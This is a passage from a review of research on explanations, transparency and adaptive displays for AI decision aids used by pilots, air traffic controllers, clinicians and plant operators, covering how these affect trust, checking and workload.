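Ideally, explanations would raise agreement in the top row and leave it low in the bottom one. Pilots agreed with the planner much less when it lacked a key fact, so they were not following it blindly. But when they could see the planner's reasons, their agreement rose in those scenarios too. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. They also note that the scenarios differed from one another. The change in agreement was not statistically significant in either row.

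If the effect is real, it occurred even though the missing information was on the same page. Every version showed a colour-coded rating of each airport's medical facilities, and the researchers had told the pilots that the planner ignored this rating. The reasons about the route, approach and runway could all be true and still make an airport without a suitable hospital look like a good choice.

### When less checking is a good sign

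The second experiment, reported by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, put 12 airline pilots under time pressure. Eleven of the pilots had more than 10,000 flying hours. They worked at a ground station and had to find diversions for six aircraft in each scenario. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft, with the same three levels of explanation. For half of the aircraft, the recommended runway offered at least an 80 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt. For the others, even the best option offered only 40 to 65 per cent.

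Trust again rose with more explanation, and checking fell. Without the chance of success, pilots opened the airport's weather report or approach chart to verify 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations. With it, they verified 28 to 44 per cent. They also looked at other airports less often, but only when the planner rated the risk as low:

| Pilots looked at another airport | Basic information | With chance of success | With reasons as well |
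|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Nearly all of the change in checking came from a single sentence giving the chance of success, which describes the planner's output rather than why it chose the runway. Adding the reasons made almost no difference. The paper's abstract also reports that pilots accepted more recommendations when given more explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant.

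Checking less saves time and does no harm if the advice is right. If pilots verified 36 per cent of 1,000 recommendations instead of 64 per cent, roughly the change in the experiment, they would make 280 fewer checks and save more than an hour and a half at 20 seconds per check. But if one in 50 recommendations were wrong and a check revealed half of the errors, pilots would miss about three more wrong recommendations. Whether the time saved is worth three missed errors depends on the harm they cause, as in the checking rule from the previous section.

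The experiment cannot show which of these happened. The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best, so it never gave pilots deliberately bad advice to catch. The experiment also had no independent standard for the best runway, so a pilot who rejected a recommendation may have been right.

The pattern of checking is somewhat reassuring, because pilots kept looking for alternatives when the risk was high and saved time when it was low. But they relied on the planner's own estimate to judge the risk. If the planner lacks a key fact, it may rate an unsuitable airport highly, and the pilot would then be least likely to check. A follow-up experiment could test this by giving some wrong recommendations a high estimated chance of success.

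### What pilots said about more detail

The German Aerospace Center's advisory system is also meant for ordinary flights. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) reports a test of a prototype with 18 professional pilots in a cockpit simulator. The prototype warned them about events ahead, such as a strong crosswind or a runway closed by snow. Half the pilots could also open pages that gave the source of each message, the system's confidence and details of the airports.

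In questionnaires after two flights, overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. After the second flight, pilots with the extra pages gave higher ratings on whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.8 against 2.7 out of 5), but with so many questions, one such difference could easily arise by chance. In interviews, however, pilots said the detail increased their trust, and they particularly valued the data source. Several wanted to click through to the original report and see how old the information was.

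Both requests would help pilots catch errors, since pilots can recognise an old weather report at once. But the study measured only what pilots said about their trust. The messages contained no deliberate errors, and events developed slowly enough for most pilots to monitor them before acting. Several pilots with the extra pages forgot they could click on a message to open its details, even without an emergency to distract them.

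### Controllers who spotted excessive caution

The most encouraging evidence comes from air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud while watching two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon searches for the best set of routes for all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the others that had affected the agent's decision.

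In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. At that rate, it would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The explanation helped because it gave the controllers one factor they could check against the speeds and judge from experience.

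Explanations did not help with every fault. Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The controllers could see that this was unnecessary, but not why Hawk did it. Falcon also displayed its complete plans, which gave the controllers more to examine, but one said it was "a lot to interpret".

The controllers were observing, so they could study the display without managing traffic or making decisions under time pressure. Their comments show that professionals can diagnose a fault from a suitable explanation, but not how often they would do so in a busy sector. The study also did not compare them with controllers who watched the same traffic without the marks.

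None of these six experiments and evaluations combines wrong advice, a comparison without explanations and time pressure:

| Study | Wrong advice | Comparison without explanations | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing, Nagendran and colleagues | No agreed right answer | Yes | None stated |
| Bedside simulation, Festor and colleagues | Yes, extreme doses | No | None |
| Landing planner, Ho and colleagues | Key fact missing in half of scenarios | Yes | None |
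| Diversions for six aircraft, Sadler and colleagues | None planned | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary flights, Ternus | None planned | Yes, for the extra detail | None stated |
| Traffic agents, Procter and colleagues | Yes, faults of the agents | No | None |

### When clinicians want an alert explained

Clinicians do not want an explanation every time. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw more need for explanations when a patient's condition was complex or unfamiliar, and when the clinician was inexperienced. One nurse said that advice about which bed to use needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which can be confused with another lung disease. Half of the participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

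The researchers also showed the clinicians alerts from a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, or ranked the reasons differently. The disagreement didn't worry them much as long as the alert was right. An alert sends someone to examine the patient, and that examination is a better check than either explanation. A recommended dose is different, because the next step may be to give it. One senior doctor would trust such a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose.

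All the alerts in this exercise were correct, so the interviews do not show whether conflicting reasons would help clinicians recognise a false alert. A warning given hours ahead also gives clinicians much more time to examine the patient than a trauma team has.

Most participants expected to learn how far to trust a tool by using it and seeing what happened to patients, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives reason to doubt that this works. In its experiments, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment, although all patients recovered at the same rate. Physicians gave the treatment to the labelled patients more often and judged it more effective for them, even when it had no effect on anyone. Most physicians did not correct the mistake after seeing the outcomes.

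### Which errors an explanation can expose

Whether an explanation helps depends partly on what has gone wrong.

| Error | Example | Can the explanation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A slipped cuff gives a normal blood pressure | Yes, if the reading is on the display |
| Irrelevant factor | An aircraft catching up at 12 knots | Yes, if the operator knows it does not matter |
| Wrong action from correct facts | An extreme dose for a correctly described patient | Only if the explanation connects the facts to the action |
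| Missing factor | An ill passenger who needs a hospital | Often not |

Explanations show both wrong inputs and irrelevant factors, so an expert can recognise them. The controllers' diagnosis is direct evidence of this for irrelevant factors. For wrong inputs it is an inference, and it doesn't hold if the designer has left the input out of the explanation to save space, as in the sepsis message that omitted the evidence against a warning.

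A list of important readings can look sensible even when the recommended action is wrong, as long as the readings are correct. The intensive care explanations had this weakness because they described the patient but not the effect of the dose. A statement such as "raises blood pressure, already high" would give the physician something to object to.

A missing factor is hardest to catch because everything on the list is true. The operator has to compare the list with everything that matters in the situation, which takes time and requires remembering the missing factor. For example, in the earlier diversion experiment, most pilots who were given only recommendations overlooked the extra traffic at Hanover.

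Designers can show operators some of the gaps in what a system considers. If a pilot enters a medical emergency into a planner that doesn't account for hospitals, the display can add "Hospitals not considered", which takes less than a second to read. Operators should learn about permanent gaps in training, since the pilots interviewed about diversions refused to judge a system's trustworthiness during an emergency. But designers can only warn about gaps that someone has noticed. To catch other gaps, operators need their own view of the situation to compare with the advice, as the physicians had when they prescribed a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation.

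## What more transparent displays do to workload and awareness

To compare a recommendation with their own view of a situation, operators need to know what is happening and have enough mental capacity left to think. *Transparency* is how much a display shows of an automated system's state, reasoning and predictions. A more transparent display could improve situation awareness, but it also gives operators more to take in. But several reviews have found that transparency can improve performance without adding to workload, which would make it an easy choice for designers.

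### Three levels of transparency

The best-known scheme for such displays is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 for people who work with independent software agents in military command. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the model partly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The model also has three levels, each including the ones before it. The table applies them to an invented self-steering ship supervised by a navigator.

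| Level | What it adds | Message on the display | Time to read everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and actions | Turning right to 060 to pass behind the ferry. | 2 seconds |
| 2 | Reasoning | Ferry crossing from the right, so we give way. Shallow water on the left. | 6 seconds |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes | Closest distance 0.8 miles in 9 minutes, likely range 0.6 to 1.0. On the present course, 0.1 miles. | 10 seconds |

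The navigator can check the reasoning against the radar or the view from the bridge. The predictions help the navigator judge whether the turn is large enough, and the range shows how uncertain those predictions are.

The reading times are based on four words a second and one other vessel. With six vessels, the full text would take a minute to read, although a chart with predicted tracks would probably be quicker. Extra information can also save effort. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that tells people what caused an abnormal situation on the road, so they do not have to guess. Workload therefore rises or falls depending on whether the display saves more thinking than it requires.

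### The claim that transparency costs nothing

The broadest evidence comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir of 17 controlled experiments. Participants responded to a system's proposals, supervised a system that acted on its own, or only monitored it. The overall trend favoured transparency. For people who responded to proposals or supervised, the reviewers found promising gains in situation awareness and performance with no added workload. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the kind of system, and how far designers had built the extra information into the main displays.

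*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites this review and two others as evidence that people can use advice more accurately without taking longer to decide. It also reports an experiment in which 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. A system recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. In 100 missions, the display showed only how the system judged the importance of each vehicle's capabilities. In another 100, the display also showed the system's calculations, the conditions the system had considered (such as rain) and their predicted effect on each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload.

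Students probably decided faster because the fuller display did part of the task for them. To choose a vehicle, they had to combine its speed, fuel use and visibility with the importance of each and the effects of the conditions. A display that works out those effects saves mental arithmetic. An explanation that only describes how a system reached its answer may save much less effort.

More information does not always help. Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments on the three-level model and found that more transparency had no apparent effect on response time or reported workload. Showing the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments further information made it worse. In the only experiment that measured situation awareness, showing reasoning and predictions improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. If performance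 falls while workload ratings stay the same, the added information may burden operators in ways the ratings don't measure.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) later tested transparency on 34 ship navigators, who were closer to the operators it is meant for. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, the navigators interpreted information from a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings without human control. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which includes this experiment, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

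This is useful evidence from trained people, but it does not establish that the extra information added no workload. Even if every navigator used every version of the display, an experiment with 34 people has only about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation, and it would often miss a smaller one. The experiment also examined traffic complexity, which matters because each additional vessel brings its own action, reason and prediction. A display that is easy to read with one ferry nearby may be too much in a crowded strait, so the finding of no effect on workload does not rule out an increase in the busiest traffic.

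### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In the strongest test with professionals, the benefit depended on what the designers made transparent. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant.

In two of the experiments, crews performed better when the displays showed the automation in individual parts of the plant. This included controllers, protective functions, automatic programs and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. If an interlock keeps a pump from starting, for example, an operator who can't see the interlock may waste time looking for a fault in the pump.

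In the other experiment, a system took control of the plant and carried out the steps of written procedures, while separate displays showed what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefit, and they advise caution about extending the principle to systems that act as independent agents.

The difference could have come from the automation or from the displays. A system that carries out whole procedures does more than an interlock and leaves the crew with less to do. Crews also had to look at separate displays to follow it. The experiments changed both at once, so they cannot show which mattered. Either way, an AI adviser that diagnoses a fault and proposes a series of actions is more like the procedure system than an interlock. The clearest benefits for licensed crews therefore come from the kind of automation that least resembles AI advice.

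### Criticism of the three-level model

The same researchers criticised the model in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), where they found that designers interpret its levels inconsistently. Some displays show information from one level at another, and designs differ even within the laboratory that created the model. In the invented ship display, "shallow water on the left" is at level 2 because it is a reason for turning right, but another designer could treat it as a basic fact about the surroundings and put it at level 1. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore test different information.

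Skraaning and colleagues also considered the experimental support unconvincing. Performance and trust only sometimes improved as the model predicts. Most workload effects were weak or not significant, and the few effects on situation awareness were small. They recommended adding a comparison group without the extra information. They also warned that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them, and cited a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency distracted operators from their main tasks.

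The 2024 student experiment partly answers these criticisms. The paper treats the model as a guide and notes that designs vary because tasks vary. Its results also support the prediction that transparency improves performance without raising workload. But the experiment compared level 1 with all three levels together, so it can't show whether the reasoning or the predictions helped. It also didn't test a version with no transparency.

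Hiding automation can be far worse than showing too much of it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed it would work safely in the background and left it out of the flight crew manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand. Skraaning and colleagues also describe hidden automation that works well, such as electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver how and saves thousands of lives a year.

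They leave open how designers should decide what to hide. One reasonable test is whether the operator may ever have to intervene. Drivers rarely need to overrule stability control, but the 737 MAX pilots had to recognise that MCAS had failed and counteract it. An operator who can reject a recommendation always has a possible reason to intervene, so an AI adviser should not be completely hidden, though its full reasoning need not always be on screen.

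### Alarms, procedures and AI support in Turin

Operators in a chemical plant have to divide their attention between AI recommendations, alarms and written procedures. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared combinations of all three. The researchers, from the Polytechnic University of Turin and partner institutions, built a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Ninety-two volunteers in four equal groups dealt with three faults, such as a failure of the pressure control in a methanol tank.

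Three groups had alarms colored yellow, orange or red by priority, while the other group's alarms were all white. Participants rated how much each form of support had helped. The table gives average ratings out of 5 for the first fault.

| Alarms | Procedures | AI support | Rating of alarm priorities | Rating of procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All white | Paper | No | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| By priority | Paper | No | 4.38 | 4.33 |
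| By priority | On screen | No | 4.27 | 4.23 |
| By priority | On screen | Yes | 4.43 | 4.26 |

For every fault, all three groups with coloured alarms rated the support for telling priorities apart significantly higher than the group with white alarms did. This is to be expected, since the white-alarm group did not have that support. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made no significant difference to how helpful people found them. These are ratings of support, so they do not show which combination made the plant safer.

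*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 chemical engineering students working in the same simulated plant, some with on-screen procedures alone and others with AI support as well. The AI gave the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm, with a short list of actions and an exact setting for a valve or cooling system. Participants with this support reacted faster, recovered from alarms sooner, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported lower workload. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

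However, the paper's detailed results show lower situation awareness with the AI on two measures, although its abstract describes an increase. Eye tracking also showed that people with AI support looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. They may have handled the fault quickly without learning as much about the plant, which would leave them less prepared if the AI were wrong.

The awareness scores can't be compared fairly, though. Amazu and colleagues list the questions researchers asked during each fault. People without the AI had to say which of two alarms needed attention first and why, while people with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. A lower score could therefore reflect a different question rather than poorer awareness.

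The experiment also does not isolate the effect of transparency, because the AI support combined a diagnosis with instructions. The researchers would have needed another group, given only the instructions, to find out what the diagnosis contributed. The participants had some knowledge of process control but were not working operators, who would know their own plant much better.

### Several possible diagnoses instead of one

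A display that gives one diagnosis may lead operators to stop considering others. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that offers several, each with a confidence level. It is meant to help operators choose the right procedure for an abnormal event, and it presents information in the order in which operators are likely to need it:

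- the most likely diagnosis, with the number of the matching procedure
- the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically
- a plant diagram that marks the systems behind the diagnosis in red, orange or yellow
- a check of whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the procedure
- a warning if a sensor seems faulty

The sensor warning could expose errors like the slipped blood pressure cuff in the sepsis example. The countdown shows part of the operator's time budget, but it may also hurry people unnecessarily, as the time limit did in the hotel-review experiment.

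The display uses progressive disclosure. Operators see the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel and have to select it to see the alternatives. This keeps the first view short, but a hurried operator may treat the display as if it gave only one answer. If the leading diagnosis has 45 per cent confidence and the next has 40, "two likely causes" would be a more accurate first message than either diagnosis alone.

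No operators have tested this display. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. The reduction in mental load they claim is therefore still a design aim. Of the control-room displays discussed here, only those in Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments have results from licensed crews.

### Heat maps and controllers' brain activity

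In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 11 expert air traffic controllers and 10 students at a French aviation school as they tested a transparent display of proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The experts, most of them instructors, had an average of 15 years of operational experience. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

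A program generated many possible sets of routes, kept mostly the best ones, and varied them to find better ones. The plain display showed the chosen routes, the instructions to give each aircraft, and how close the aircraft would get to each other. The other display added a heat map of the routes the program had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely fly, and red areas showed where it would come within seven nautical miles of another. A controller could use the map to see why a right turn was better than a left one, or how long the turn could wait.

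Eight electrodes on the scalp recorded the same two kinds of brain rhythm as in the earlier experiment with blurred pictures. The estimated workload was significantly lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), by about the same amount for experts and students. Most of the variation in the workload estimate came from differences between people. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total variation, but about a fifth of the variation within individuals.

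The controllers' opinions of the displays do not fit this result easily. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, is an earlier account of the experiment, which also included a display that explained the solution as a series of pictures. All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students preferred it too, while three chose the heat map and one the pictures. Controllers worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar and that studying it could increase their workload in real traffic.

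The two accounts also differ on the questionnaire results. Both combine ratings of the same two statements, one about liking the display and one about wanting to use it in future. Hurter and colleagues report significantly higher ratings for the plain display, whereas Cartocci and colleagues report that the heat map made participants more willing to use the system. Until someone explains the difference, these ratings are poor evidence for either display. Both accounts report that students were more open to the AI than experts were.

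The brain recordings and the controllers' worries may both be right, because they concern different situations. In the experiment, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had up to a minute to study one solution, with no other aircraft to direct. A heat map could make that task easier but still get in the way when a controller has 15 other aircraft to watch. Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, so they can't show whether the lower workload led to better control.

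### Why measures of workload disagree

Researchers can estimate workload in several ways, and each captures something different. The most common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap, and it does not interrupt the task because people usually fill it in afterwards. But by then they may not remember a difficult half-minute accurately, and averaging the ratings can hide a large change in one of them.

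A secondary task measures spare capacity. For example, an operator managing the plant might also press a button whenever a light comes on. If the main task takes up more capacity, the operator presses later or misses the light. This measures behaviour rather than opinion, but it adds work and can change how the operator does the main task.

Brain and eye signals can follow workload from moment to moment. Cartocci and colleagues divided their recordings into one-second pieces. However, tiredness and stress also affect brain signals, and pupils respond to emotion and brightness as well as mental effort. In the Turin comparison, Abbas and colleagues found that different signals pointed in different directions:

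| Measure | With AI support | Simplest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire | Lower | Less demanding |
| Pulse | Lower | Less demanding |
| Pupil size | Smaller | Less demanding |
| Electrical conductance of the skin | Higher | More aroused or stressed |
| Time looking at one point | Longer | Deeper thought, interest or confusion |

A researcher could have concluded from skin conductance alone that AI support made the task more stressful, but would have concluded the opposite from the questionnaire alone. Agreement between several measures is therefore stronger evidence than a significant result on one of them.

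Awareness scores can also include workload. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, one of the questionnaires in the Turin experiments, uses this formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The awareness score is understanding minus demand plus supply, where demand is how complex and changeable the situation seems and supply is how much attention the person has available. Someone who scores 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 14 for supply gets 15 − 12 + 14 = 17. If a new display makes the situation seem simpler and demand falls to 8, the score rises to 21, although the person understands no more than before. Asking operators what is happening and what will happen next avoids this problem, as long as every group gets the same questions.

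Lower workload is not always better. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an upside-down U relationship between workload and performance. People make more errors when a task overwhelms them, but also when it demands so little that they become bored and stop paying attention. A display that reduces workload further during a quiet night shift may therefore not help.

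### Overload that an average hides

Even an accurate measure of workload can mislead if researchers report only the average. Suppose that an operator has nine quiet minutes and one minute of emergency, with these levels of workload:

| Display | Nine quiet minutes | One minute of emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40% | 85% | 44.5% |
| Transparent | 38% | 103% | 44.5% |

The averages are identical, but with the transparent display, the emergency requires more capacity than the operator has, so the operator must delay or drop something, perhaps a check of the recommendation. Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that transparency had no drawbacks.

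The student experiment with uncrewed vehicles had a similar result. Some participants also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. On average, this information had no effect on workload or decision time, but the participants who saw it reported higher workload and took longer when the system's confidence was lower. The extra care may have been worthwhile, since they also rejected more wrong advice, though they accepted less of the right advice. An operator with half a minute to decide would take longer when the system's confidence was lower.

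The Turin researchers collected data that could reveal such peaks. They divided their eye-tracking recordings into the calm period before any alarm, the first critical alarm and the later flood of alarms. But Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results across the faults when they compared the groups with and without AI support. Comparing the groups during the flood of alarms alone would show more directly whether the AI support reduced workload when people had the most to do.

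## Adjusting explanations to workload and stress

A display could avoid overloading operators by showing them less during a flood of alarms. An *adaptive explanation* changes its length, form or timing with the operator's state or the situation. The software measures or predicts the operator's state, chooses a level of explanation, changes the display, observes the result, and then repeats the cycle. For example, it might cut a 40-word explanation to 10 words when a controller's workload rises, and restore the full text when the workload falls.

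It is hard to tell whether changing the display reduced the operator's workload. If workload drops after the change, the shorter text may have helped, or the traffic may have eased. Software that can't distinguish these causes may keep repeating a change that does nothing.

### What can trigger a change

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks | A pilot touches an item to see more | An overloaded operator may not ask |
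| The situation changes | A medical emergency brings hospital access to the top of the list | The crew may be calm or overwhelmed |
| Body signals indicate overload | Brain activity crosses a threshold | False alarms |
| A learned policy predicts a benefit | The software shows more evidence to someone who seems too trusting | The prediction may not fit this person |

Letting operators request explanations, as in the progressive disclosure at Alicante, requires no sensors, and operators always know why the display changed. In interviews after the heat-map experiment, controllers told Cartocci and colleagues that AI support would be most useful on demand, when workload was high or traffic was complex. But asking takes attention, and in the MIT flight simulator, most pilots stopped using a chat assistant that waited for their questions.

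### Modes in the alternate-airport assistant

The German Aerospace Center has developed a tablet application that adapts to the type of emergency. Niermann, Küls and colleagues, in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, report that crews can take up to 20 minutes to choose a diversion airport. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in that time, and may leave good options behind. The assistant compares airports on 16 categories of information and recommends three. The crew selects one of four modes, which changes how much each factor counts:

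- *Situational Awareness* runs in the background during normal flight and weights the factors fairly evenly.
- *Medical* favours a short flight, good weather, and quick access to a hospital.
- *Technical* favours suitable approaches, a short flight, spare runway length and maintenance.
- *Land ASAP* favours a short flight, good weather on landing, and approaches that the crew and aircraft can still manage.

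The mode also changes the order of factors in the explanation table, which lists the most influential first. The amount of detail changes only when pilots touch an item or switch to a comparison that greys out whatever the three airports have in common. Pilots can also replace the third airport with one they choose, to see why their choice ranks lower.

Because the crew selects the mode, the display doesn't change unexpectedly. But a crew that selects Medical when the more urgent problem is technical gets the wrong priorities. Niermann and colleagues plan to have the aircraft trigger the mode automatically, which would save the crew a step but make the display less predictable.

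Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the interface in workshops. The paper states that the assistant significantly reduces pilots' cognitive load, but it reports no workload measurements to support this.

### Less guidance when brain signals indicate overload

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, tested a system that does respond to the pilot's state. A sensor under a virtual-reality headset tracks blood flow at the front of the brain. From this, software estimates whether the pilot's working memory, perception and attention are each underloaded, overloaded or in the best range. A language model then chooses what to show, following 28 rules based on these principles:

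| Pilot's state | Form of guidance | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Underloaded | Visual cues and text, often with sound | More detail |
| Best range | Visual cues and sound | Instructions with some context |
| Overloaded | Visual cues, with little or no sound | Essential commands only |

The visual cue is a ghostly hand that points to the next control.

Eight licensed pilots used the system for pre-flight checks in a virtual cockpit. The researchers compared it with an ordinary checklist and with guidance that changed at random, which helps show whether matching the display to the brain signal matters or whether any variation would do. According to the abstract, pilots with the adaptive system were more often in the best range for working memory and perception, and finished sooner. In the detailed results, however, the time saving was not statistically significant, and random guidance did better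 than the adaptive system on perception.

The pilots were following a checklist and faced no emergency, so the experiment concerns instructions rather than reasons for a recommendation. The signal is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues cite research in which brain activity rose with mental load but fell once the load exceeded a person's capacity. Low activity could therefore mean that a pilot is either bored or overwhelmed, and the rules prescribe opposite displays for these two states.

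### A policy that weighs trust against workload

The rules in that system came from theory and interviews with three experts. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, instead learned from data when to show more detail. In each mission, their online participants searched 15 buildings, some of which held gunmen, and chose light or heavy armour for each building. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. A robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70 per cent of the time.

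The robot's report had three levels of detail. The low level gave the robot's finding and recommendation, the medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered, and the high level added seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers built the model using data from 196 people who each completed one mission at every level.

The model assumes that a person is always in one of four states, combining low or high trust with low or high workload. The software can't see the state, so it keeps a running estimate. For each building, it goes through these steps:

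1. It notes what the robot recommends and whether its previous recommendation was right.
2. For each level of detail, it predicts how the person's trust and workload are likely to change.
3. It chooses the level with the lowest expected cost over this building and later ones.
4. It observes whether the person follows the recommendation and how quickly, and updates its estimate.

Such a model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Markov* means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action.

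Gunmen were present in half of the buildings, so when the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30 per cent chance that it has missed them. Following the recommendation takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while choosing heavy armour always takes 7. Without further evidence, a person therefore does better to reject every recommendation of light armour. High trust wastes time here, and the software can try to reduce that trust by showing more information.

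Showing more also takes time. In the fitted model, the average response takes 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 in the high one. The software combines the two goals using a weight w between 0 and 1:

total reward = w × decision reward + (1 − w) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative because they measure lost seconds. The table shows the value of each goal, calculated from the model's figures, for one building where the robot recommends light armour.

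| w | Value of moving from high to low trust | Value of moving from high to low workload | When the policy shows the thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Never |
| 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.2 | When high trust is very likely |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.1 | More often |

The researchers then tested the three policies on 197 new participants. Always showing the thermal images produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive policies came between the fixed low and fixed high displays on both measures. With w at 0.91, participants made better decisions than with a fixed medium display but took longer.

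Akash and colleagues correctly conclude that their policies let a designer choose the balance between accuracy and speed. But the experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from estimating trust and workload, because it didn't include a policy that switched between the low and high displays at random. Such a policy would probably also fall between the two displays in accuracy and speed.

It is also unclear what the two states, trust and workload, mean. In the model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 98 per cent of the time and people with low trust reject it almost every time, so "trust" means little more than agreement. A slow response may mean high workload, or just that seven images take longer to look at. In the reward formula, a person with a given level of trust is equally likely to follow a right recommendation and a wrong one. The formula therefore leaves out the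 main benefit of thermal images, which is that people can check whether the robot is right.

Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not account for how rapid changes in the level of detail affect trust or workload. They fitted the model to missions in which the level of detail never changed, but the policies sometimes changed it from one building to the next.

### The CODA project

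CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, was a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. It tried to adapt to air traffic controllers by predicting their workload and proposing to hand some of their work to an AI before a peak. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU's research database CORDIS, describes other options, such as requesting a split of the airspace sector.

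CODA first has to predict the controller's tasks. According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, the researchers started with a model that listed upcoming tasks in order, but they had too little data to make it accurate. They replaced it with a simpler method that estimates how likely each type of task is in the next few minutes. An electrode headset and a skin sensor provide signals about the controller's mental state.

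Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out how the assistant would decide when to step in. It rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. Each pair of ratings gives a score:

score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

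The highest of the three scores determines the mode. In *Manual* mode, the assistant only monitors and informs. In *Proactive-Light*, it proposes taking over a task and waits for approval. In *Proactive-Strong*, it takes over the task unless the controller vetoes it.

The design prevents constant switching partly by using a higher threshold for moving up a mode than for moving back down. In an invented example, current traffic has a weight of 0.4 and expected traffic a weight of 0.6, and the assistant moves up to Proactive-Light at 2.5 and back down at 1.8. Medium traffic that will soon be high scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, so the assistant starts making proposals. At the peak, high traffic that will soon be medium scores 2.4, but the mode stays the same because the score is still above 1.8. The score must also stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. If the estimate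 of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable, the assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong.

This design limits the assistant to routine tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. Controllers keep every task that involves separating aircraft.

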